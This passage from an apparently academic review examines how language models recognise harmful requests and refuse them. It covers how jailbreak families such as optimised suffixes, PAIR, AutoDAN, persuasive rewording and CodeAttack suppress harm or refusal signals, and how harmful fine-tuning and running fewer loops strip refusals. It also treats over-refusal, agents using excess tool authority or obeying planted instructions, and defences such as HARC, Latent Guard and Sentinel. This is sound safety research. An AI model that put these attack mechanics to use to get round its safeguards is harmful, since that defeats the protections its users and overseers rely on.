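where $H$ is the strength of the harm signal, $g$ is the strength of the link from recognition to refusal, and $\theta$ is a threshold. With $g = 1$ and $\theta = 0.5$, the model refuses a request with a harm signal of 0.9. If a jailbreak lowers the signal to 0.4, the model complies, yet a probe with a cut-off of 0.2 still marks the request as harmful. This looks like a failure of the link, although $g$ has not changed. Halving $g$ and leaving the signal at 0.9 would also make the model comply. To locate a failure, researchers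 therefore need to know how strong the harm signal is, as well as whether it is there.

### What jailbreaks change inside the model

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues argued that jailbreaks leave a model's recognition of harmful requests intact. They trained classifiers to sort early hidden states into jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and harmless requests, and accuracy reached at least 97% by the sixth layer in all ten chat models. But a classifier with a separate label for jailbreaks can succeed by detecting their unusual format, without finding anything that marks the request as harmful.

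Their evidence from the middle layers is more direct. Hidden states there decoded into negative words for plain harmful requests, but into words of ambiguous tone for jailbreaks. To imitate this disruption, the researchers replaced a middle-layer hidden state with a signal taken from harmless requests. The attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose from 11% to 79% in Vicuna-7B and from 0.2% to 24% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only from 0% to 2% in Llama-2-7B-chat. This shows that the middle layers influence refusal in some models. It doesn't show what a jailbreak damages, because replacing a hidden state can remove information about harm along with any tendency to refuse.

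Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of format by building their harm score from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, then applying it to successful jailbreaks. They tested three kinds: suffixes found by automated search, persuasive rewording, and prompt templates. The table shows how often these jailbreaks scored closer to the harmful requests than to the harmless ones, with the score measured at the end of the request and averaged over layers.

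| Harmful prompts the model accepted | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an optimised suffix | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| In a jailbreak template | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Reworded persuasively | 42% | 65% | 75% |
| Plain, without a jailbreak | 94% | 59% | 55% |

Suffixes lowered the refusal score but nearly always left the harm score positive, as expected if they break the link between recognizing harm and refusing. Persuasion often removed the harm signal as well. In Llama 2, 58% of the successful persuasive prompts were closer to the harmless requests than to the harmful ones. The attack types can't be cleanly sorted by whether they remove the harm signal, however, since templates removed it from Qwen2 more often than persuasion did.

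Harmful requests that models accept without any jailbreak are evidence against the claim that refusals fail at the link between recognizing harm and refusing. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, more than 40% of these requests were represented as closer to harmless requests than to harmful ones. Some may be borderline cases, since models probably tend to accept the mildest requests in a benchmark. For the rest, strengthening the link would not help, because the model barely recognizes the harm.

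A positive score is also an easy standard to meet. Zhao and colleagues note that the best cut-off may not be zero, and a jailbreak could leave the score positive but much lower than it would be for an ordinary harmful request.

### Profiles of recognition and refusal

Weng and colleagues measured the strength of both signals just before the answer. Their perception score, $P$, averages harmfulness-probe outputs over selected attention layers $\mathcal{L}_P$. Their decision score, $D$, averages the Refusal Writing Score over selected MLP layers $\mathcal{L}_D$:

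$$P = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}_P|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}_P} \frac{s_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}_D|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}_D} \mathrm{RWS}^M_\ell$$

Here $s_\ell$ is the probe's output before it becomes a probability, and $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are its mean and standard deviation on the training prompts. Dividing by $\sigma_\ell$ stops layers with large raw values from dominating the average.

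In the three models shown, harmful requests that were correctly refused scored high on both $P$ and $D$, and ordinary harmless requests scored low on both. ReNeLLM, a jailbreak that disguises a request inside another task, had the lowest $P$ of the jailbreaks, a fairly low $D$ and the highest success rate, so its success seems to begin with weak recognition of harm. PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request, and AutoDAN, which generates templates automatically, had higher $P$ but still low $D$. Optimised suffixes left $D$ close to its value for plain harmful requests and succeeded less often.

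This last result seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that suffixes suppress refusal. But Weng and colleagues averaged over all attempts in each family of attacks, including failed ones, while Zhao and colleagues looked only at successful attacks. Both results would follow if a suffix strongly suppresses refusal on a minority of prompts and has little effect on the others.

Together, the measurements suggest that rewording or disguising a request is more likely to weaken recognition, while adding text around it is more likely to affect refusal alone. PAIR and Qwen2's templates are exceptions.

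### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, look for a separate explanation for each successful jailbreak. They argue that even explaining jailbreaks by family is too broad, because the same attack may work differently on a request about violence than on one about hacking.

The LOCA method starts with a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It then looks for the fewest changes to the model's hidden states on the jailbreak that bring the refusal back. Each change affects one token and one concept. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent a hidden state as a combination of a few directions, many of which people can interpret.

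Trying every combination of token and concept would take too long, so LOCA estimates the effect of each. For token $i$ and concept direction $v$, the estimate is

$$d(i, v) = \left(\nabla_{h_i} K \cdot v\right)\left((h'_i - h_i) \cdot v\right)$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence between the model's first-token predictions for the two prompts, $h_i$ is the jailbreak's hidden state, and $h'_i$ is the state of the matching token in the plain request. The first factor is how quickly the divergence changes as the hidden state moves along $v$, and the second is how far along $v$ it would have to move to match the plain request. If the factors were −2 and 0.3, the change should reduce the divergence by about 0.6. LOCA makes the most promising change, recalculates all the estimates and repeats.

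LOCA restored the first token of the refusal with an average of six to eight changes in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Gemma 3 27B, it needed about nine changes and succeeded only from layer 36 onwards. Two earlier methods, which averaged their estimates over tokens and chose all their changes at once, usually failed even after 20 changes. On Gemma 2 2B, LOCA did worse when Kumar and Ahuja made it choose all its changes at once, with or without averaging over tokens.

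In Llama, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's request at layer 3, but by layer 15 it mostly changed template tokens and punctuation. This is consistent with a signal that moves from the request to the template.

An AutoDAN prompt stopped Llama from refusing a request about acquiring illegal firearms, and two changes at layer 11 restored the refusal. One strengthened a concept that responds to harmful requests, at a template token, and the other weakened a concept that responds to harmless requests for computer code. The jailbreak had apparently weakened the model's signal that the request was harmful and made the request resemble ordinary programming. An explanation of the same jailbreak at layer 3 took five changes and was harder to understand. The final change strengthened a concept associated with harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely, and the researchers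 think they probably misinterpreted that concept.

These results show that small, specific changes can be enough to restore a refusal, but they are weaker evidence against a global explanation. LOCA searches for each set of changes separately, so it would produce separate explanations even if every jailbreak suppressed the same few concepts. Comparing how often the same concepts recur across jailbreaks would be a better test. The main measure also checks only whether the first token matches the original refusal. Kumar and Ahuja checked some complete answers and report cases where the first token was misleading.

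### Harmful fine-tuning

Retraining can remove refusals without any change to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The model began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training data, but its harm score, measured at the end of each request, hardly changed even with 400 training examples.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can remove refusals without removing recognition. It's less clear that the damage occurs between recognition and the refusal signal, because Zhao and colleagues report a similar result for the model's representation of refusal. If both signals remain but the model complies, fine-tuning may have changed how later computation uses the refusal signal. Alternatively, the score may not detect the change, because it measures similarity to two average hidden states, and a small difference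 in one important direction would barely affect it. The result covers only light, narrow fine-tuning, and heavier training could still damage recognition.

If harmful training can leave recognition intact, later safety training might restore refusals without undoing everything else that the harmful training changed. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, tested this in Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. From each starting model $M$ they made two versions:

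$$M_G = T_G(M), \qquad M_{B \to G} = T_G(T_B(M))$$

$T_G$ is safety training and $T_B$ is harmful training, each on 1,000 examples. Both versions received identical safety training at the end and had attack success rates near zero on HarmBench.

The researchers then gave both versions the same new harmful examples. If $R(q)$ is the attack success rate after $q$ of them, the extra damage to the previously exposed version is

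$$\left[R_{B \to G}(q) - R_{B \to G}(0)\right] - \left[R_G(q) - R_G(0)\right]$$

This difference was positive early in the retraining at all three sizes. Two models can therefore pass the same refusal test but differ in how easily they lose their refusals, which a developer who tests only the finished model would miss.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a difference inside the models before this retraining. At several layers and four points in each answer, they decoded the hidden state into its 20 most likely words. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how each layer's state would carry through to the last layer. The simpler logit lens does not account for this. A language model then judged which words named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it, and which reflected recognition of a hazard or a safety measure. In one example, "phishing" appeared among the decoded words while the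 4-billion-parameter model was refusing. After retraining on 200 harmful examples, the model used the word in a harmful answer to the same prompt.

The previously exposed versions had more such words on average at every size, but the difference was small. The largest average gap, in the 4-billion-parameter model, was 0.106 words per list of 20, or about one extra word in every nine lists. The gap also depended on the decoding method. In a comparison using one training run per size, it was 0.10 to 0.12 with the Jacobian lens and −0.006 to 0.052 with the logit lens. Human annotators confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms as relevant to their prompts, but this check did not validate the model's decisions about whether a word named a harmful means or merely recognised a hazard.

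The retraining result is therefore more convincing than the internal measurement. It doesn't show that the accessible words made the model more fragile, since earlier harmful training could have caused both the accessibility and the fragility. The exposed version also received 1,000 more training examples. Training another version on 1,000 harmless examples instead would show how much of the fragility comes from the harmful content.

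### The same request in another language

A change of language can weaken refusals even when nobody is attacking the model. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied this in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and the major Indian languages. They used matched harmful and harmless prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it sends each token through only a few of its many specialised networks.

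At layer 11 of 19, the harmfulness directions for the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the English direction and 0.95 with one another. The change in hidden states that accompanied refusal was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction in every layer and was largest near the end of the network. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the uneven refusals do not result from a failure to detect harm.

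The model detects harm along the same direction in English and the Indian languages, but the signal is weaker in the Indian languages. Harmful and harmless prompts differed along this direction by 37.4 in English and by only 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, and a probe was about 7 percentage points more accurate in English.

The steering experiment is also consistent with a weak harm signal. The researchers took harmful requests in Indian languages that the model had answered and added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 as it generated each token. The model then refused 65% of them, compared with 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same size made the model refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. Strengthening the harm signal could trigger refusal, so the link between the two must still work to some extent in those languages. When the researchers added the direction during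 only a single pass, its effect disappeared before the output, so refusal in this model seems to build up over many tokens of reasoning.

The link may also vary by language. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan identified the ten experts in each layer whose use correlated most strongly with harm. English shared five to seven of these experts with each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two at layer 18. If safety training strengthened refusal mainly through the experts used for English, it might have less effect on requests in other languages. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers present this explanation only as a possible mechanism.

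They also found that attention in the last layer opposed refusal. When they halved its output, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and predicted ordinary text only slightly worse. A late expert layer also promoted refusal, and attention opposed it, in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model that answered without reasoning. That model complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English.

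### Running a model with fewer loops

A recurrent-depth model reuses the same block of layers several times. If $f$ is the block, $x$ the input and $h_k$ the hidden state after $k$ loops, then

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x)$$

An operator of a recurrent-depth language model can save computation by running fewer loops, without changing the weights. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects safety. Their main models were from the Ouro family, which was trained with four loops. The "Thinking" versions had extra training in reasoning.

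| Model and loops | Harmfulness probe, AUC | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given real help | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, 4 loops | 0.982 | 88.7% | 15.0% | 7.9% | 78.3% |
| Ouro-1.4B, 1 loop | 0.960 | 66.4% | 40.0% | 27.0% | 43.3% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, 4 loops | 0.986 | 87.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 77.5% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, 1 loop | 0.967 | 30.6% | 17.3% | 62.2% | 30.8% |
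| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, 4 loops | 0.989 | 88.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 80.0% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, 1 loop | 0.982 | 59.6% | 13.3% | 34.4% | 51.7% |

The probe lost very little accuracy with one loop, but the models helped with harmful requests far more often. An operator probably wouldn't choose one loop for the smaller models, because much of their text became incoherent. The researchers excluded that text from the safety figures. Two loops are a more realistic choice. With two loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking still solved 69.2% of the maths problems, but it helped with 20.5% of harmful requests, more than five times the usual rate. The larger Thinking model was much less affected and helped with 5.4%.

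Incoherent text doesn't explain the whole effect. Azizi and colleagues also compared the probabilities of a compliant sentence and a refusal, without generating any text. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the compliant sentence was more likely for 40.5% of harmful prompts with four loops and 77.0% with one. The share barely changed for harmless prompts. The larger Thinking model showed no effect on this test.

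The AUC values need the same caution as other probe results on familiar benchmarks, because the probe may rely largely on wording. They show only that some information correlated with harm remains after one loop, so the later loops may add a finer judgement of harm that this probe did not need.

A further experiment linked the failure to the refusal direction. After one loop, this direction had a cosine of 0.41 to 0.49 with its final version in the smaller models and 0.84 in the larger one, which also lost fewer refusals. The information was present but not yet in the form that later computation normally uses. Adding the final direction after one loop raised Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's refusals of harmful requests from 32% to 91% and of harmless ones from 49% to 69%. In the other two models, it raised both kinds of refusal by similar amounts. The missing direction therefore explains the failure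 well in one model but only partly in the others.

Removing layers from ordinary models had a different effect. With two of its 28 layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 62.5% of its maths accuracy but 89.4% of the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. Li and Harris had found that skipping layers in a version of Llama 3 greatly increased harmful answers, so the effect of reduced computation on refusal varies between designs. In recurrent-depth models, training at randomly chosen depths reduced the problem, which suggests that safety training at full depth had never required refusal to work at shallower depths.

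Harmful help under jailbreaks was also more common with fewer loops. When the harmful prompts were re-run with three jailbreak templates, the strongest template raised Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's rate of harmful help from 8.0% to 71.7% with four loops and from 44.7% to 83.0% with one.

### Why models refuse harmless requests

Two studies explain over-refusal differently. Zhao and colleagues suggest that shallow features of a prompt can trigger refusal even when the model represents the request as harmless. Their harm score placed all the harmless prompts that Llama 2 refused closer to harmless requests than to harmful ones, along with 92% of those refused by Qwen2 and 79% of those refused by Llama 3. Weng and colleagues attribute over-refusal to increased recognition as well as increased refusal writing. They compared harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused with those it answered. The refused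 prompts had a higher average $P$ in all three models, as did refused prompts from EVOREFUSE-TEST, another over-refusal test set.

The measurements are compatible, since refused prompts can score higher than answered ones and still be closer to harmless requests than to harmful ones. Weng and colleagues also found that $P$ was lower for over-refused prompts than for plainly harmful requests. The disagreement is about whether the small increase causes the refusal, which it could in a model with a low threshold.

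Zhao and colleagues measured harm at a better position than Weng and colleagues did. Weng and colleagues measured $P$ just before the answer, where probe scores can reflect whether the model is about to refuse. If their probe partly detects refusal, $P$ will be higher for refused prompts even if the model doesn't represent them as more harmful. This is less of a problem at the end of the request, where Zhao and colleagues measured. But their harmless examples included XSTest prompts, so similar wording could have made the refused prompts score as less harmful.

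The two teams also used different measures and models. Zhao and colleagues averaged over all layers of the residual stream, which could hide an increase that appears in only a few layers. Weng and colleagues used attention outputs from selected layers, where such an increase would be easier to see. The models Zhao and colleagues studied date from 2023 and 2024, so later changes in safety training could have altered the cause of over-refusal.

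Researchers could settle much of this by applying both measures at both positions in the same models, using refused and answered prompts with closely matched wording. They would also have to lower the harm signal at the end of the request in refused prompts, without directly changing the refusal signal. If the models then answered, false recognition of harm was a cause of the refusals, but if they kept refusing, something else in the prompt was triggering refusal. Both causes probably occur, since about a fifth of the refused harmless prompts in Llama 3 fell on the harmful side.

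### What refusal cannot express

Agents can cause harm even when the user's request is harmless, because they act through tools as well as writing answers. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files from one folder, and the agent might use a tool with access to the whole account. That is more access than the task needs, but refusing would leave the task undone. The safe response is to delete the files with access to that folder only.

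Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that refusal cannot express this limit because it accepts or rejects the whole action. If $\text{auth}(a)$ is the authority that action $a$ uses and $A$ is the authority that the user granted, the action stays within its permitted scope when

$$\text{auth}(a) \subseteq A$$

A safe action must also do what the user intended and must not follow instructions that someone else planted, for example in a document the agent reads. A test that records only refusals would score an agent that used the folder tool the same as one that used the account-wide tool.

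Li and Zhao cite earlier studies to argue that the problem is common. In one, models used no more authority than they needed on fewer than 15% of requests, even without an attack. In another, a model trained to resist planted instructions carried out harmful ones in 78% of attacks that lacked the usual warning words. The model had refused one such attack before this training, which suggests that the training taught it to react to wording at the expense of its earlier judgement.

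They conclude that training cannot make actions safe, because the text a model reads does not specify what the user has authorised. They want a separate system to check every action against explicit permissions. An external check makes sense because it does not depend on the model's judgement, but the claim about training goes too far. A user or developer can state permissions in the prompt, and a model could learn to follow them, if imperfectly. The narrower argument that refusal is not enough still holds. A model that recognised that the account-wide tool exceeded its permission, and reliably refused to use it, would still have to choose the folder tool to complete the task safely.

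## Methods for making recognition lead to refusal

When a model recognises that a request is harmful but answers it anyway, a developer can retrain the model so that recognition leads to refusal more reliably. The developer can also use a probe to detect the recognition and intervene when the signal is high. Both approaches depend on how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

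In the simplified picture where a model refuses if $gH > \theta$, suppose that $\theta$ is 0.5 and training doubles the link strength $g$ from 1 to 2. The harm signals $H$ in this table are invented.

| Request | Harm signal, $H$ | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 0.9 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful, with a signal weakened by a jailbreak | 0.4 | Answers | Refuses |
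| Harmless but alarming | 0.3 | Answers | Refuses |
| Harmful and well disguised | 0.1 | Answers | Answers |

The stronger link fixes the second case, but it causes an over-refusal in the third and does nothing for the fourth. Lowering a probe's threshold has the same effects. A fall in attack success therefore means little unless the tests also include harmless requests that sound harmful and harmful requests that the model barely recognises as harmful.

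### Harm and refusal at two positions

In *HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen the link between recognition and refusal by retraining models. They worked mainly with the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and started from the harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues found in activations over the prompt tokens. In Llama, the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27 of 32. Chua and colleagues argue that this late separation lets a jailbreak suppress one signal without suppressing the other.

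They also looked for the same two signals while the model writes. They averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of harmful answers, harmless answers and refusals, and computed

$$v^{\text{resp}}_{\text{harm}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v^{\text{resp}}_{\text{refusal}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{refusal}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}$$

The models normally refuse harmful requests, so the researchers erased the refusal direction to get harmful answers. At layer 27 of Llama, the harm and refusal directions each still resembled their counterparts at the other position, but their cosine with each other during the answer was only 0.27. In Qwen, the two directions became more similar with depth, and their cosine during the answer rose from 0.42 at layer 12 to 0.69 at layer 27.

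The researchers then measured the four signals for successful jailbreaks from three families. The table gives the pattern at layer 27 of Llama.

| Prompt | Harm signal at the end of the request | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | High | High | High |
| DAN (asks the model to adopt a persona) | High | Low | High |
| PAIR (rewrites the request) | Negative | High | High |
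| CodeAttack (disguises the request as code) | Low | Low | Moderate |

The PAIR row is puzzling because these prompts should have failed if a high refusal signal reliably caused refusal. The row also contradicts the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. It is the opposite of what Weng and colleagues found, which was that PAIR left recognition fairly strong and refusal writing weak. The two teams measured recognition at different positions and refusal by different methods, so PAIR's internal effect is still uncertain.

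The paper's main finding, shown in the last column, is that as a model writes a harmful answer, its hidden states come to resemble those typical of harmful answers, even when it does not recognize the request as harmful. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model knows what it is producing. A simpler explanation is that harmful and harmless answers have different subjects. A model writing about explosives will have hidden states related to explosives whether or not it judges the text harmful. Comparing harmful answers with legitimate ones on the same subjects would distinguish between these explanations.

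The refusal signal during these answers also has more than one possible explanation. Chua and colleagues believe it arrives too late to change the model's response. But they defined the direction as the difference between refusals and harmful answers, so those harmful answers must on average score lower along it than refusals. If harmful answers score higher than harmless ones, the signal could simply have been too weak to cause a refusal, regardless of when it arrived.

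### What the coupling loss rewards

HARC trains a small set of added weights, about 1% of the model's size for Llama, to raise both signals on harmful requests. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the hidden state at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the hidden state at the last template token and the refusal direction. The losses for a harmful and a harmless request are

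$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

Each term is a hinge with margin $m = 0.5$, so it stops contributing once its signal has gone far enough. A matching pair of losses applies to the average hidden state over the first 32 tokens of the answer. Some invented values show how the loss for a harmful request works.

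| State of the model | $p_{\text{harm}}$ | $p_{\text{ref}}$ | Harm term | Refusal term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises harm, but refusal is weak | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Misses the harm, and refusal is weak | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Both signals are strong | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The refusal term is 0.4 in the first two rows, so training pushes the refusal signal up by the same amount whether or not the model has recognised the harm. The loss therefore trains each signal to match the request's label, and a model could satisfy it with two separate detectors that don't influence each other. A term such as $\max(0, p_{\text{harm}} - p_{\text{ref}})$ would come closer to the stated aim. It would be 0.5 in the first row, where the harm signal exceeds the refusal signal, and 0 in the second.

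The model may still learn a causal link, because using the harm information it already has could be the easiest way to decide when to raise the refusal signal. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect. Every 200 steps, they recompute the directions from the partly trained model and blend them with the old ones. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were much more similar in the trained layers (25 to 28 in Llama) and in later layers. But similar directions don't establish that one signal causes the other. A more direct test would add the harmfulness direction to harmless requests before and after HARC and check whether it causes more refusals afterward.

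Two ordinary loss terms accompany the coupling. The first trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests. The second has ten times the weight of any other term and penalises KL divergence from the original model's predictions on harmless requests.

### How much of the improvement comes from coupling

The main results in *HARC* cover four attacks: PAIR, persuasive rewording, DeepInception and CodeAttack. The paper calls its measure attack success rate, but it is the average of a judge's 1-to-5 scores, rescaled to 0 to 1. A value of 0.25 could therefore mean that a quarter of the answers were fully harmful and the rest were refusals, or that every answer gave a mild warning or general information.

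Each cell in the table gives the result for Llama-3.1-8B first and Qwen2.5-7B second.

| Method | Mean harmfulness under attack | Harmless XSTest requests refused | Mean score on ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430, 0.632 | 10.9%, 9.1% | 0.668, 0.714 |
| Supervised refusal training | 0.157, 0.257 | 23.9%, 33.9% | 0.647, 0.630 |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 0.067, 0.324 | 48.8%, 16.5% | 0.645, 0.703 |
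| Circuit breakers | 0.120, 0.509 | 11.3%, 5.7% | 0.666, 0.701 |
| RepBend | 0.078, 0.019 | 87.8%, 100% | 0.551, 0.462 |
| CAST | 0.355, 0.589 | 28.3%, 12.6% | 0.559, 0.698 |
| HARC | 0.092, 0.133 | 3.5%, 2.6% | 0.670, 0.717 |

Circuit breakers, a 2024 method, train a model to move its hidden states on harmful content away from their original values, which interrupts the harmful answer. The method doesn't depend on the model refusing when it recognizes harm. RepBend also changes the hidden states during training, while CAST adds a refusal direction as the model runs.

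HARC has the best balance of the three measures. RepBend's low harmfulness on Qwen is not useful in practice, because the model refused every harmless XSTest request. On Llama, preference training reduced harmfulness more than HARC did, but the model refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Adding preference training after HARC lowered Llama's harmfulness further, to 0.015, but raised Qwen's from 0.133 to 0.260.

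The clearest evidence about coupling comes from the paper's ablation, which removes parts of the loss one at a time. The average in this ablation covers only three attacks and excludes DeepInception.

| Loss terms | Mean harmfulness under attack | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 0.180, 0.312 | 23.9%, 33.9% |
| With the KL penalty | 0.233, 0.400 | 6.5%, 9.6% |
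| With coupling at the prompt as well | 0.120, 0.147 | 3.9%, 5.7% |
| With coupling during the answer instead | 0.113, 0.217 | 7.8%, 10.4% |
| Everything | 0.120, 0.173 | 3.5%, 2.6% |

Adding coupling to the same training about halved harmfulness, so the hinge terms do help. Most of the reduction in over-refusal relative to ordinary refusal training came from the KL penalty, which any of the other training methods could also have used. Coupling at both positions was no better against attacks than coupling at the prompt alone. This weakens the case for the response-side terms, which were meant to catch requests that the model fails to recognise at first.

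CodeAttack is the kind of attack they were meant to catch, and HARC helped only a little. Llama's score fell from 0.350 to 0.290 and Qwen's from 0.417 to 0.340. In Llama, coupling during the answer alone did better, at 0.220. Chua and colleagues explain the weak result by saying that the loss gives almost no training signal when a hidden state is perpendicular to the harmfulness and refusal directions. The mathematics points the other way. For a hidden state $h$ with cosine $p$ to a fixed direction, the size of the gradient of $p$ is

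$$\lVert \nabla_h\, p \rVert = \frac{\sqrt{1 - p^2}}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

which is largest when $p$ is 0. A likelier explanation is the training data, which contained none of the CodeAttack test prompts. HARC can extend to new disguises only if the model gives them a harm signal similar to the one it gives ordinary harmful requests, and for CodeAttack it does not. Chua and colleagues make a similar point when they suggest including disguised requests among the examples that define the directions.

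The method also worked on larger models, but it made them refuse more harmless requests. In Llama-3.1-70B, mean harmfulness fell from 0.618 to 0.064, and even the CodeAttack score fell from 0.688 to 0.242. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.8% to 6.5% on XSTest and from 2.0% to 7.4% on CoCoNot, a second over-refusal test. In Qwen2.5-72B, they rose from 0.4% to 3.5% on XSTest and from 2.7% to 14.8% on CoCoNot. The fall in over-refusal at 7 and 8 billion parameters may therefore not hold for the larger models that people are more likely to deploy.

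### Using the harm signal as a filter

A developer who doubts that training can reliably link recognition to refusal can filter the inputs without changing the model. Zhao and colleagues propose Latent Guard, which averages their harm score over all layers at the end of the request and flags the request if the average is positive. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to set the two reference points. It adds almost no computation because it uses hidden states that the model already produces when it reads the request.

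The researchers compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe. The test used prompts that each chat model had handled wrongly. Each cell shows Latent Guard's accuracy first and Llama Guard's second.

| Prompts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak with an optimised suffix | 100%, 100% | 91%, 99% | 100%, 98% |
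| Persuasive jailbreak | 42%, 0% | 65%, 7% | 75%, 18% |
| Jailbreak template | 100%, 76% | 100%, 50% | 54%, 91% |
| Plain harmful request that the model accepted | 94%, 46% | 59%, 37% | 55%, 59% |
| Harmless request that the model refused | 100%, 84% | 79%, 50% | 92%, 50% |

Latent Guard won 11 of the 15 comparisons and tied one, with its largest advantage on persuasive jailbreaks. However, it fails wherever the model itself fails to recognize harm, as with the templates in Qwen2, most of which Llama Guard caught. An independent classifier also has weaknesses, but they may differ from the model's.

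The last row shows that Latent Guard could also reduce over-refusal if a developer used a negative score to override a mistaken refusal. But the refused prompts came from XSTest, and probes often lose accuracy on new data. A developer would need to measure false alarms on ordinary traffic before relying on a cut-off of zero.

### Choosing a reminder

Weng and colleagues' method, Sentinel, reads the perception score $P$ and the decision score $D$ at each layer after the model has processed the request but before it begins to answer. A small classifier uses these scores to estimate whether the request is harmful and whether the model is about to refuse. Sentinel then adds a safety reminder, a reminder to be helpful, both, or neither to the prompt, and the model answers the result.

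A safety reminder makes sense when the readings suggest that the request is harmful and the model will answer it, and a helpfulness reminder makes sense when they suggest that the request is harmless and the model will refuse it. Sentinel adds text that might change whether the model refuses, and it relies on the model to respond to that text. It doesn't alter the link between recognition and refusal inside the model.

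Weng and colleagues tested eight models that answer without reasoning first.

| Treatment | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless but alarming requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 96.0% | 88.7% |
| Always a helpfulness reminder | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Always a safety reminder | 30.5% | 85.2% |
| Always both | 45.7% | 76.7% |
| Sentinel using $P$ only | 39.9% | 74.3% |
| Sentinel using $D$ only | 37.2% | 67.5% |
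| Sentinel using both | 35.2% | 55.7% |

The rates without a reminder are so high because the researchers chose prompts on which the models had already failed, which exaggerates the benefit of any change to the prompt. Even the helpfulness reminder reduced successful jailbreaks by more than a quarter, probably because many depend on exact wording and adding a sentence breaks them. The fair comparison is therefore between Sentinel and the other reminders. Sentinel let through slightly more jailbreaks than a constant safety reminder but refused far fewer harmless requests.

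Using both signals also worked better than using either alone, which is practical evidence that recognition and refusal carry different information. Neither signal was enough to choose well, though, since more than half of the harmless requests that had previously been refused were still refused. Sentinel refused only 0.13% of ordinary harmless requests. The researchers kept all versions of a request together in either the training or the test data, but the same attack family could still appear in both, so the results may not extend to unfamiliar attacks.

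### Rereading the conversation during the answer

A filter that runs before the answer can check for harm only once. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) checks repeatedly as the model writes its answer. At regular intervals, the system copies the conversation and adds the template tokens that normally open the model's turn. In one version, the model then writes up to 20 tokens as if it were starting a new answer. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the original answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original answer. In the other version, a linear probe reads the hidden states at the added tokens, so the model doesn't have to write any extra tokens.

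The inserted tokens matter because the harm signal is easiest to read there. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Zhang and colleagues found that the hidden states of harmful and harmless conversations overlapped just after the prompt. As the answer got longer, the two groups separated clearly at inserted template tokens but became more mixed at the latest word of the answer. Weng and colleagues saw a similar pattern in reasoning models. A model may hold information about harm throughout and combine it mainly at positions where it was trained to choose between answering and refusing.

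The main test gave each model the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B on four sets of harmful requests. Deep alignment is Qi and colleagues' method of training on interrupted answers, and self-examination means asking the model whether its own answer was harmful.

| Method | Harmful answers stopped | Harmless XSTest requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
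| Original model | 0–1% | 14.0% |
| Deep alignment | 47–61% | 12.8% |
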